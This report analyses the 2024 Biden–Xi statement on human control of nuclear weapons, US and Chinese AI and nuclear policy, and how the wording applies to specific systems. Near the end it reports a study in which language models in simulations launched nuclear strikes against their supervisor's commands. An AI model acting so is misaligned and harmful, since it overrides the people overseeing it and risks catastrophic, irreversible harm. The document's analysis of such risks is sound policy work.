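# The November 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

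## Nuclear command, artificial intelligence and US–China talks before Lima

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and, for the first time, jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This sentence, the Lima statement, appears in both governments' readouts, which are summaries that each side published separately and the other did not sign. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessLIVE (2024), called it a first-of-its-kind step on nuclear arms and artificial intelligence (AI), two subjects on which progress had been elusive, and added that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. The two governments had discussed the matter little before the meeting.

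### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders, transmit their decision and execute or cancel a nuclear order. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count over 250 components in the American system, which grew piece by piece over decades. The system has to meet an "always/never" requirement that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off by accident or without the president's authority. These aims conflict because making it easier for the president to launch may also make a mistaken launch easier.

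The Pentagon divides nuclear command and control into five functions, some of which, such as planning and training crews, go on in peacetime. To examine human control, it is more useful to follow one crisis through its stages: detection, assessment, decision, transmission, and execution or cancellation. Most of the detail below is American, because the United States publishes far more than China. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Saalman (2026) found that China's official releases offer guiding principles but few operational specifics, so most information about the Chinese system comes from secondary sources.

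American satellites detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and elsewhere then track the missile. China is building a similar system. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) cite the Pentagon's assessment that China has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly spot an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. AI could use pattern recognition to pick out a missile from the background sooner than an operator would. An academic at Dalian Maritime University, whose 2022 article Saalman summarises, expected AI to make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Cortino and Murphy raise the opposite risk, that an adversary could use AI to disrupt the sensor data.

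Officers must next assess whether the signal is a real attack, where it is heading and how large it is. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, Anya Fink describes the main American safeguard, "dual phenomenology", which requires the assessment to draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. AI could merge these streams and estimate how likely an attack is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for a joint command network across all the services, in which AI would take in, sort and analyse information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command into that network. If a single model processes both the radar and the satellite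 data, however, one flaw in the model could affect both readings, and the second check would offer less protection than it appears to.

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters states that their use requires the president's explicit authorisation. Senior officials, including the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advise the president in a conference beforehand. A land-based missile can travel between continents in under thirty minutes, and the steps before the decision and the mechanical steps after it take up much of that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. In China, nuclear authority rests with the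 Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, according to a US-sponsored report that Saalman cites. AI could be used at this stage to condense the warning data, rank possible responses or predict what the opponent would do next. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, said that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping a person in the loop.

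American commanders then send the order as an emergency action message to missile silos, bombers and submarines, over phone lines, undersea cables, satellites and aircraft that serve as flying command posts. In China the order would most likely go straight from the Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command in between to save time. Software could route a message around damaged links or detect an intruder on the network, but an attacker could also use it to interfere with orders or imitate them. Congress addressed this step in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, writing that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities.

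Finally, crews carry out the order or stand down. The Pentagon defines this work to include terminating nuclear operations and disabling weapons as well as firing them. Commanders can recall a bomber in flight but not a ballistic missile. AI could assist with maintenance and guidance at this stage or, in the extreme case, replace the crew, so that a weapon fires without any human input.

Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many nuclear command systems. They assume that it mainly serves support functions such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it has little part in launch authority, targeting or decision support in a crisis. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and outsiders cannot confirm it because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems highly secret.

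### Four terms

A human in the loop is a person who must act before a given step can be completed. For instance, a missile stays in its silo until its crew has checked the order and acted on it. The term applies to a particular step, so a system may have a person in the loop at launch but none in the processing of radar data. The United States made keeping a human in the loop its declared policy in 2022. Biden and Xi used a looser phrase, "human control". States generally agree that human control matters in nuclear decisions, but SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* reports no consensus on how to define it or put it into practice.

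Decision support is software that filters information, assesses threats or recommends options to the person who decides. For example, a program might evaluate a hundred possible responses to an attack and show the president only the three with the lowest expected casualties. A human is still in the loop because the president chooses, but the program has discarded the other ninety-seven options.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. For example, if satellites and radars both showed missiles heading for the silos in Montana, the president might fire the missiles in those silos before the incoming ones arrived. American doctrine in the Cold War was that the ability to retaliate deterred a Soviet attack, and a country that waits may lose the missiles it would retaliate with. Critics reply that the time pressure invites a launch by accident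 or miscalculation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, defenders of the present American posture answer that the president can launch on warning but doesn't have to, since enough US forces would survive a first strike. The practice matters for AI because it leaves little time to decide, and saving time is a large part of what AI offers a commander.

China has declared that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. Under this policy, China would not respond with nuclear weapons even if an opponent sank much of its fleet with conventional missiles. It reaffirmed the policy in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. According to the Pentagon, China has also been putting in place an "early warning counterstrike" strategy, which Kristensen and Korda liken to launch on warning. This strategy is compatible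 with no first use only if the warning is correct, because the other side has then already fired. A Chinese launch based on a false warning would be an unintended first use. China therefore has a strong interest of its own in the quality of its detection and assessment, whatever it tells other governments.

### Two unequal arsenals

Kristensen and Korda estimate the two countries' warheads, as of January 2026, as follows.

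| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | about 34 |
| In storage, available for use | 1,930 | about 586 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | about 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none |
| Total | 5,042 | about 620 |

The American stockpile is about six times the size of the Chinese one. The count of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is the least certain figure in the table because it is based partly on private remarks by US officials. China has long kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, and most of them are probably still in storage.

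The Chinese arsenal is growing, but the rate is disputed. SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 warheads over 2025. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the Pentagon as putting the stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" and noting a slower rate of production. Schneider distrusts the figure because he thinks the Pentagon has a poor record of assessing China's growth, and he cites Cotton's remark that China had outpaced every earlier American estimate. At the time of the Lima meeting, the most recent Pentagon figure in the press was 500 operational warheads, with more than 1,000 probable by 2030. A thousand warheads would be little more than a quarter of today's American stockpile.

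This gap is also the usual explanation for China's refusal to negotiate over its nuclear forces. *Nuclear Arsenal of China*, a secondary reference page and a weak source, reports that Beijing rejects three-way talks with Washington and Moscow on the grounds that its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. A freeze at present levels would make China's inferiority part of a treaty, and equal limits would mean little unless the larger powers first made deep cuts. The argument is consistent with China's description of its forces as the minimum that national security requires, and with its claim, quoted in The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*, that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". On this view, the burden lies with the countries that have thousands of warheads, and in 2024 Chinese officials urged other nuclear powers to adopt no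 first use themselves.

Secrecy probably plays a part too. China has never formally detailed its arsenal, whereas New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, required both parties to exchange data about theirs. Such an exchange is riskier for a smaller force if its survival depends on an enemy not knowing where all its weapons are.

Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, sees the build-up as less defensive. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises his view that it grew largely out of a belief that the United States was being assertive because it saw China as weak, and that its broader aim was to undermine US confidence in its own dominance. If Zhao is right, a smaller numerical gap would not by itself persuade China to negotiate limits, because they would stop the build-up before it had achieved its purpose. He also notes that many senior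 Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy, which is a reason for caution about any account of its motives, including his.

### From Woodside to Lima

In the year before Lima, the United States and China held two sets of official (Track 1) talks, one on nuclear arms and one on AI. Either could have covered who or what decides to use a nuclear weapon. In unofficial (Track 2) exchanges between scholars and former officials, Chinese academics said that their country's nuclear policies had not changed and that Western assessments were exaggerated. The two governments were further apart in the wider diplomacy on military AI. In September 2024, the United States supported the non-binding text from the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but China did not join it.

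The main events between the two governments were these:

- 15 November 2023: Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and Biden announced that experts from both countries would discuss the risks and safety of AI. Analysts had told reporters beforehand that nuclear command was a likely subject for agreement, but, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), neither Biden's remarks nor the White House readout expressly linked AI with nuclear weapons.

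- November 2023: In the same month officials of the two countries briefly resumed talks on nuclear arms. Those talks had stalled by the time of the Lima meeting, and a senior US official had publicly expressed frustration with China's responsiveness.

- May 2024: The two governments held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva. Reuters reported the general belief that these talks had not touched on decisions about nuclear weapons.

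- 5 November 2024: Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Biden's remaining time for any agreement with Xi ran to 20 January 2025.

- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi met in Lima for about 90 minutes, their last meeting before Trump took office, and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi also said, as MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported, that China was ready to work with the new administration.

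## The published texts and what they affirmed

Washington and Beijing published three English accounts of the Lima meeting within a day. The White House released its readout on 16 November. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' first account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is time-stamped 08:28 on 17 November. A spokesperson added a second, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), just after noon. All three contain the sentence on human control, but the wording around it differs.

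### The three texts side by side

Each account introduces the subject of AI in the same way, by recalling that the two governments had held a candid and constructive dialogue on it and had co-sponsored each other's resolutions at the UN General Assembly. The clauses that follow compare like this:

| Subject | White House readout | First Chinese readout | Spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
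| Risks and safety | "affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | absent | "affirmed the need to deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Cooperation and benefits | "promote AI for good for all" | "promote AI for good for all" | "promote AI for good and for all" |
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | "stressed the need to maintain human control" | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" |
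| Military AI | "stressed the need" to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | absent | "stressed the need" for "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

In its first readout, the ministry reported that the presidents wanted cooperation on AI and wanted everyone to benefit from it. It left out their view that AI carries risks and that armed forces should develop it with care. In this version, the nuclear sentence directly follows "AI for good for all", with no mention of danger to explain why it is there.

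The overview restored both passages, in the same order as the American text. The spokesperson placed them among the "common understandings" reached at Lima, before turning to the two sides' differences. The spokesperson presented the new text as "a bit more" on the context and the discussion, not as a correction.

The difference between "stressed" and "affirmed" matters less than it seems to, because "stressed" was probably the choice of the ministry's translators and not a signal from the government. Han Mo and Yang Yijun, reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, filed the Chinese text of the first readout from Lima. It uses the ordinary Chinese verb for "stressed", *qiangdiao*, three times for Xi's own remarks, but not in the sentence on AI and nuclear weapons. That sentence says the two presidents "believed" (*renwei*) that their governments had held a good dialogue on AI governance,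 and "affirmed the need" (*queren you biyao*) for international cooperation. Its last clause adds that the two sides "should maintain" (*ying weichi*) human control. The translators split this long sentence in English and had to supply a verb for the final part.

The omissions, however, did not arise in translation, since the Chinese text also lacks the passage on risks and safety and the one on military AI. The shorter version was still circulating on 18 November, a day after the spokesperson had published the fuller account in English, when the newspaper Nanhai Today ran the same sentence in its copy of the readout, *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024).

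The Chinese original also ties the nuclear clause more closely to AI than the ministry's translation does. In Chinese, the clause ends a single sentence about AI governance. In the translation, as in the White House readout, it is a separate sentence that doesn't mention AI, so the reader has to infer the connection from the neighbouring sentences. The overview joins it to the clause on military AI in one sentence. Journalists made the connection explicit. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a brief that appeared between the ministry's two texts, says the presidents called for human control "instead of AI". The Reuters report in the Bangkok Post, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), says they agreed that human beings "and not artificial intelligence" should make these decisions. Neither phrase is in the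 governments' own nuclear sentence. Both are fair interpretations, but they narrow its meaning somewhat, because a simple sensor wired to fire a missile after an explosion would also take the decision out of human hands, without any AI.

### What the overlap can prove

The similarity between the American readout and the Chinese overview suggests that the two governments agreed on a text in advance. Both present the same ideas in the same order and with the same verbs ("affirmed", "affirmed", "stressed"), but the Americans wrote "address" and "military field" where the Chinese wrote "deal with" and "military domain". This pattern is much more likely to arise when two offices translate or adapt one agreed passage than when two note-takers summarise a conversation.

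Alternatively, the spokesperson could have worked from the White House readout, which was probably public by noon in Beijing. That would explain the overview, but the first Chinese readout already had the phrase "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" word for word, along with the reference to the UN resolutions and the line about AI for good. For that text to be copied too, Beijing would have had to borrow it from the Americans that evening, Lima time, and then cut it. Prior agreement is the simpler explanation, though the texts alone are not enough to confirm it.

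Other parts of the same documents make it more likely that the two governments negotiated the wording of the AI passage. Their accounts of the Taiwan discussion hardly overlap. The White House recorded that Biden called for an end to destabilising Chinese military activity around the island. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded no such call and instead reported him as saying that the United States did not support "Taiwan independence". But both governments listed the same seven principles for their relationship, such as preventing conflict and upholding the UN Charter, in nearly the same words but in a different order. In the Chinese readout, Xi says that the two teams had worked out guiding principles through consultations. The AI passage resembles this negotiated list much more than it resembles the competing accounts of Taiwan.

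None of this explains why the ministry left two passages out of its first readout. It seems unlikely to have objected to the content of one of them, the sentence on military AI, because the language is China's own. *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a Chinese government paper on military AI for the United Nations, traces the call for a "prudent and responsible" attitude to an initiative that China launched in 2023. Most of the first readout covers Xi's remarks, and an editor may have shortened the joint passages to make room for them.

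The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw a hint of reluctance in the Chinese text's placement of the nuclear line at the very end of the main body. Its analysis cites earlier reports that Washington had been pushing an unwilling Beijing towards such an agreement. The placement adds little to the evidence from those reports, because the ministry put all the joint points after Xi's and Biden's individual remarks and put AI last among them. The nuclear clause would therefore have come near the end whatever Beijing thought of it. In the overview, the same sentence appears in the middle because the spokesperson went on to discuss disagreements.

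### An agreement without a document

The two governments issued separate accounts of the Lima meeting rather than a joint statement. The sentence on nuclear weapons does not define "human control" or "the decision", and it includes no provision for verification or follow-up. The American readout lists channels that the leaders wanted to continue, including defence policy talks, meetings on maritime safety and contacts between theatre commanders, but it does not assign work on the nuclear sentence to any of them.

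A treaty requires an intention to be legally bound, and none of the three texts expresses one. The Lima statement is a political commitment, so a government that abandoned it might lose credibility but would not breach a legal obligation. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the readout would state the point "as an agreement" (Sullivan 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*), but the White House used the verb "affirmed". Beijing's term, "common understandings", is closer to Sullivan's description but has no legal force either. Sullivan also acknowledged that Trump's team had given no assurance that it would carry the agreement forward.

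The sentence did not create an institution or a set of rules. In March 2025, SIPRI (2025) found that no dedicated governance framework existed for AI in nuclear systems, and that existing initiatives had concentrated on human control over nuclear decisions. By that account, at Lima two major nuclear powers agreed on the issue that had already received the most attention.

Both governments published the sentence under their own names, so neither can easily claim that the other invented it. They did less in November 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on television that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI) reports that no written statement from those talks included the agreement. According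 to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry did write about keeping AI under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

### "The need to maintain"

The wording of the Lima statement commits the two presidents to little. To affirm something is to declare a position, possibly one the speaker has held for years. "The need to" describes a requirement but leaves unstated who must meet it, and the sentence contains no "will" or "will not". "Maintain" presupposes that human control already exists. Even a president who denied the need to maintain human control would imply that he had it.

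Both presidents could therefore affirm the sentence without changing any system or procedure and without admitting a shortcoming. If they had written "establish human control", reporters would have asked which country lacked it. "Guarantee" would have raised the question of how either government could prove it had kept its word.

The presupposition that humans already control the use of nuclear weapons matched the declared US policy of keeping a human in the loop, but China's command system is much more secretive. Each president in effect accepted the other's account of his country's present arrangements, which outsiders such as Kristensen and Korda can only assume is accurate.

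"Maintain" implies that human control exists and that the two countries need to keep it, so a government that later handed the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine would contradict its own president's published position. A gradual change would be much harder to identify, because neither government described the arrangement it meant to preserve. A military staff could let software prepare a little more of the leader's choice each year and claim at every stage that humans still had control.

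The Chinese text carries the same presupposition, since its verb *weichi* also means to keep up something that exists. However, the Chinese clause is ambiguous about what the two countries should keep. It can mean keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is how the ministry translated it, or keeping to a decision that humans control the use of these weapons. The second reading presupposes more than the English does, because both governments would already have made such a decision.

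### The declarations of 1998 and 2022

American and Chinese leaders had made broadly similar nuclear declarations before. On 27 June 1998, in Beijing, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Each side was promising to remove the other's territory from the targets stored in its missiles from day to day.

The pledge changed little in practice. The United States had made a similar one with Russia in 1994, and said that it no longer aimed its missiles at any country in peacetime. China stored its warheads separately from its missiles, so its crews could not have fired a nuclear weapon immediately anyway. American crews, at least, could restore the target data within minutes. The main practical benefit was that a missile launched by mistake would not be aimed at an enemy city. Politically, the pledge was a public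 sign that the two countries did not regard each other as immediate enemies.

Neither government could check whether the other had complied. A satellite can photograph a silo but not the coordinates in a missile's guidance computer, and a nuclear power would be very unlikely to show those to foreign inspectors. Even an inspector who saw that the computer held no Chinese or American target would know only that this was true on the day of the visit.

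The second declaration was a joint statement on 3 January 2022 by the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. They affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had first agreed in 1985. The sentence expresses a judgement about nuclear war and required no change in any state's forces, so inspectors had nothing to verify.

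In the same statement, the five leaders reaffirmed that they did not target their weapons at one another or at any other state. This extended the 1998 promise to more countries but made it no easier to check. They also said they intended to maintain and strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and Vladimir Putin publicly ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. He had not technically broken the statement's most famous line, because he had not fought a nuclear war, but the statement had not prevented him from threatening one.

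The Lima statement is closest to the 2022 passage on unauthorised or unintended use. Both concern launches that no responsible leader has chosen, and both refer to maintaining something that supposedly exists already. The Lima statement added the phrase "human control", which moved the subject from where missiles point, or whether anyone could win a war, to who decides to use nuclear weapons. It was weaker in form than the 2022 declaration, which the five leaders issued as a common text. It was also less definite than the 1998 pledge. Clinton and Jiang could not observe whether a missile had a forbidden target, but they knew what would count as a violation. Biden and Xi left that unclear because they did not specify how much a machine could shape a nuclear decision before it was no longer under human control.

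## What the sentence covers, tested on particular systems

The Lima statement looks narrow beside the stricter formula that the United States had adopted for its own forces two years earlier. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment".

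| | US formula, 2022 | Lima statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | the president | not stated |
| The human's part | "in the loop" | "control" |
| Before the decision | "informing" | absent |
| The decision itself | "to initiate" | "to use" |
| After the decision | "executing" | absent |
| Ending nuclear use | "terminate" | absent |
| Reach | "all actions critical to" these steps | not stated |
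| Strength of the promise | "will maintain" | "affirmed the need to maintain" |

### Informing, executing and terminating

"Informing" covers detecting and assessing an attack and preparing options. The US formula requires a person to take part in each critical step of this work. The Lima statement has no equivalent requirement. A government could let software turn raw satellite data into a warning that no officer reviews and still comply, as long as a human made the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

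"Executing" refers to the steps that follow the decision. If a president ordered a strike and software then authenticated the order, assigned the missiles and fired them, a human would have controlled only the decision. This would satisfy the Lima wording but not the American wording.

"Terminating" means stopping, for example by holding back the next salvo. The American wording requires a person here too, which rules out some automation that might sound like a safety measure, such as a program that cancelled a launch by itself whenever it classified the alarm as false. This restriction is sensible because an enemy who broke into the program could disarm the country. The Lima statement does not mention ending nuclear use.

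It is safer to read the Lima wording as covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and not the information behind it, because diplomats already had words for the broader commitment. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Seoul REAIM text repeated that phrase two months before Lima, but Biden and Xi affirmed "human control" without the rest of it. One could still read their wording more broadly, since a leader who acts on a false picture assembled by software does not control much. "Control" is also more demanding than "in the loop" in one respect, because an officer who presses a button whenever a screen turns red is in the loop but controls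 very little.

### The American commitment in 2026

The US formula has survived as a declaration, but the order that applied it to AI has probably lapsed. In October 2024, a month before the Lima meeting, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The prohibition applied only to AI used "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human, so a slow, unintended loss of human judgement would probably not have violated it.

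Other parts of the framework dealt with that slower problem. They classed AI as "high-impact" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. An AI missile-warning system seems to fit that definition well. Agencies had to test high-impact systems in realistic conditions, teach operators how the systems fail, and guard against over-reliance.

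Congress adopted a narrower principle in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 (reproduced in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI legislation) states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's nuclear decisions. The principle covers executing those decisions but not informing them. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, takes it to allow AI in early warning and strategic communications (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*). The section is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", and it does not by itself ban any particular system.

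The Trump administration restored the fuller wording in May 2026. In its national report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, quoted by the Arms Control Association, it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear use. But it dropped the phrase "all actions critical to", so it is less clear whether a person must take part in every important step or only at some point in the process.

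On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance". The 2024 framework implemented Biden's memorandum, so its nuclear prohibition and its rules for high-impact systems were almost certainly rescinded too. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human "on the loop", who can interrupt an automatic action but does not have to approve it first, would satisfy this definition, but the 2022 formula required more.

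The administration may not have meant to weaken the nuclear policy, which it had reaffirmed only weeks earlier. The memorandum ordered a classified annex and a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, both within 90 days, and the annex could contain a nuclear rule. But China could not rely on such a rule, because the annex is classified. Public assurances by commanders, such as the promise General Cotton made as head of Strategic Command to keep a person in the loop, do not bind their successors.

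Congress could restore part of the prohibition by statute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would be legally binding, though it covers much the same moment as the Lima statement. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. The House passed its version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026).

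### Six systems

The verdicts below take both formulas literally and assume a government that wants to automate as much as it can without breaking its word.

| System | Lima statement | US formula |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retaliation, such as Russia's Perimeter | Incompatible if no person acts after the attack; otherwise compatible | Incompatible if no person acts; otherwise unclear |
| Authority delegated in advance to commanders | Compatible | Unclear |
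| Autonomous nuclear delivery vehicle | Compatible if a person orders the strike; unclear if it patrols armed | Unclear |
| AI-directed conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| AI-recommended strike options | Compatible | Compatible if a person takes part; how much is unclear |
| AI assessment of missile warning | Compatible | Compatible only if a person takes part |

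The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. By most public accounts, the leaders switch the system on during a crisis. It then monitors for signs of nuclear explosions on home soil and for loss of contact with the high command. If it detects both, a few officers in a deep bunker gain the authority to fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the rest of the force. Russia was not a party to the Lima statement, but the United States or China could in principle build something similar.

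If the machine fired by itself with no officers present, this would be the clearest violation of the Lima wording. The leader who switched the system on would have decided in advance to fire under certain conditions, but if that counted as human control, so would any automatic weapon that somebody had once turned on. With the officers present, a human makes the final decision, and the Lima statement does not specify which human. The US formula is harder to apply because it concerns decisions "by the President", who in this scenario is probably dead. Software would also have done all the informing. Russia maintains, in a 2026 report quoted by the Arms Control Association, that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. That is true of the bunker version of Perimeter, at least if the officers are free to refuse.

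Delegation in advance involves no AI. A president might authorise certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington, as Eisenhower did in the 1950s. The Lima statement allows this because humans would remain in control throughout, even though letting a dozen people start a nuclear war may be more dangerous than letting one. The wording of the US formula leaves it unclear whether an authorisation signed months earlier counts as a decision by the president to initiate nuclear use, and therefore whether such delegation is allowed.

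An autonomous delivery vehicle is a weapon that finds its own way to the target. The usual example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a warhead across an ocean. Autonomy after launch is not new, since ballistic missiles have always flown without a crew, and the Lima wording requires nothing more if a president has ordered the strike. The wording is harder to apply to a vehicle that leaves port armed before anyone has decided to attack and waits for a signal. If it loses contact and its software treats the silence as an order, the machine has made the decision to attack. A human still controls that decision if the vehicle is designed to wait or return home, but nobody outside the programme could tell which design it used.

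The US formula raises further doubts about such a vehicle. A slow one might travel for days, and the president could change his mind in that time, so the promise of a human in the loop for terminating nuclear use would seem to require a working radio link. Choosing a different city is probably an action "critical to executing" the decision, unlike steering around an obstacle. The definition of "in the loop" that the Pentagon adopted for weapons in 2012 requires a human operator to select and authorise the specific targets. A drone that picked its own target would not meet that definition, even if a president had sent it.

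Neither formula applies to conventional strikes on nuclear forces. An AI could locate China's mobile missile launchers and direct non-nuclear missiles at them without violating the Lima statement. Yet this may be one of the likelier ways for AI to bring about nuclear use. If China began to lose its launchers, its leaders would have to choose between firing the remaining missiles and risking their loss. A conventional attack on U.S. nuclear forces could also lead to nuclear use, since the U.S. Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that nuclear weapons might still help to deter non-nuclear attacks with "strategic effect". The threat of such strikes could do harm even in peacetime. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that AI able to track another country's nuclear forces could set off an arms race if that country came to doubt that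 it could retaliate. In each case humans would decide to build or fire the weapons, so neither president would have broken the commitment made in Lima.

A more ordinary use of AI is to recommend strike options. The Lima statement permits a program to draw up all the options, provided that the leader chooses among them. The US formula treats the options as part of informing the decision and so requires a person, but it does not specify whether that person must write the options, check them or only deliver them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, criticise "human-in-the-loop" as a vague label because a system that advises commanders can shape a lethal decision without executing it.

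The quality of such advice is a separate question, and there is now some evidence on it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial language models on 76 scenarios of nuclear escalation. In each scenario, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time, which should not have changed the answer. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. That share rose for three of the models when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible.

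These were general-purpose models answering multiple-choice questions, not military systems with classified data, and Jensen and colleagues did not try to reproduce how a general staff would use them. But the inconsistency matters because the president would normally see only one set of recommendations. If running the same program again could have produced a different set, his choice would depend partly on chance. An unreliable system would be worse still if it could also carry out its recommendations. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which language models in simulations launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands. The missing word "executing" would matter most with a system of this kind.

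### A worked example of missile warning

The difference between the two formulas matters most in practice when AI assesses missile warnings. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why a final human decision is a weak safeguard if the warning is poor.

Suppose that an AI system examines every event that might be a missile attack, such as a flash of heat or an unexpected rocket. It catches 99% of real attacks. It raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 harmless events. A real attack accounts for 1 event in 1,000,000. In 100 million events there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would catch 99. There would also be 99,999,900 harmless events, and the system would raise a false alarm for about 10,000 of them. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

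99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

A president who heard only that the system "catches 99% of attacks" might well assume that an alarm was 99% certain to be a real attack, and would be wrong by a factor of about a hundred. The Lima statement would still be satisfied, because a human would be deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

Better detection would hardly help. If the system caught every attack instead of 99% of them, an alarm would still be real only about 1% of the time. For half of all alarms to be real, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000,000.

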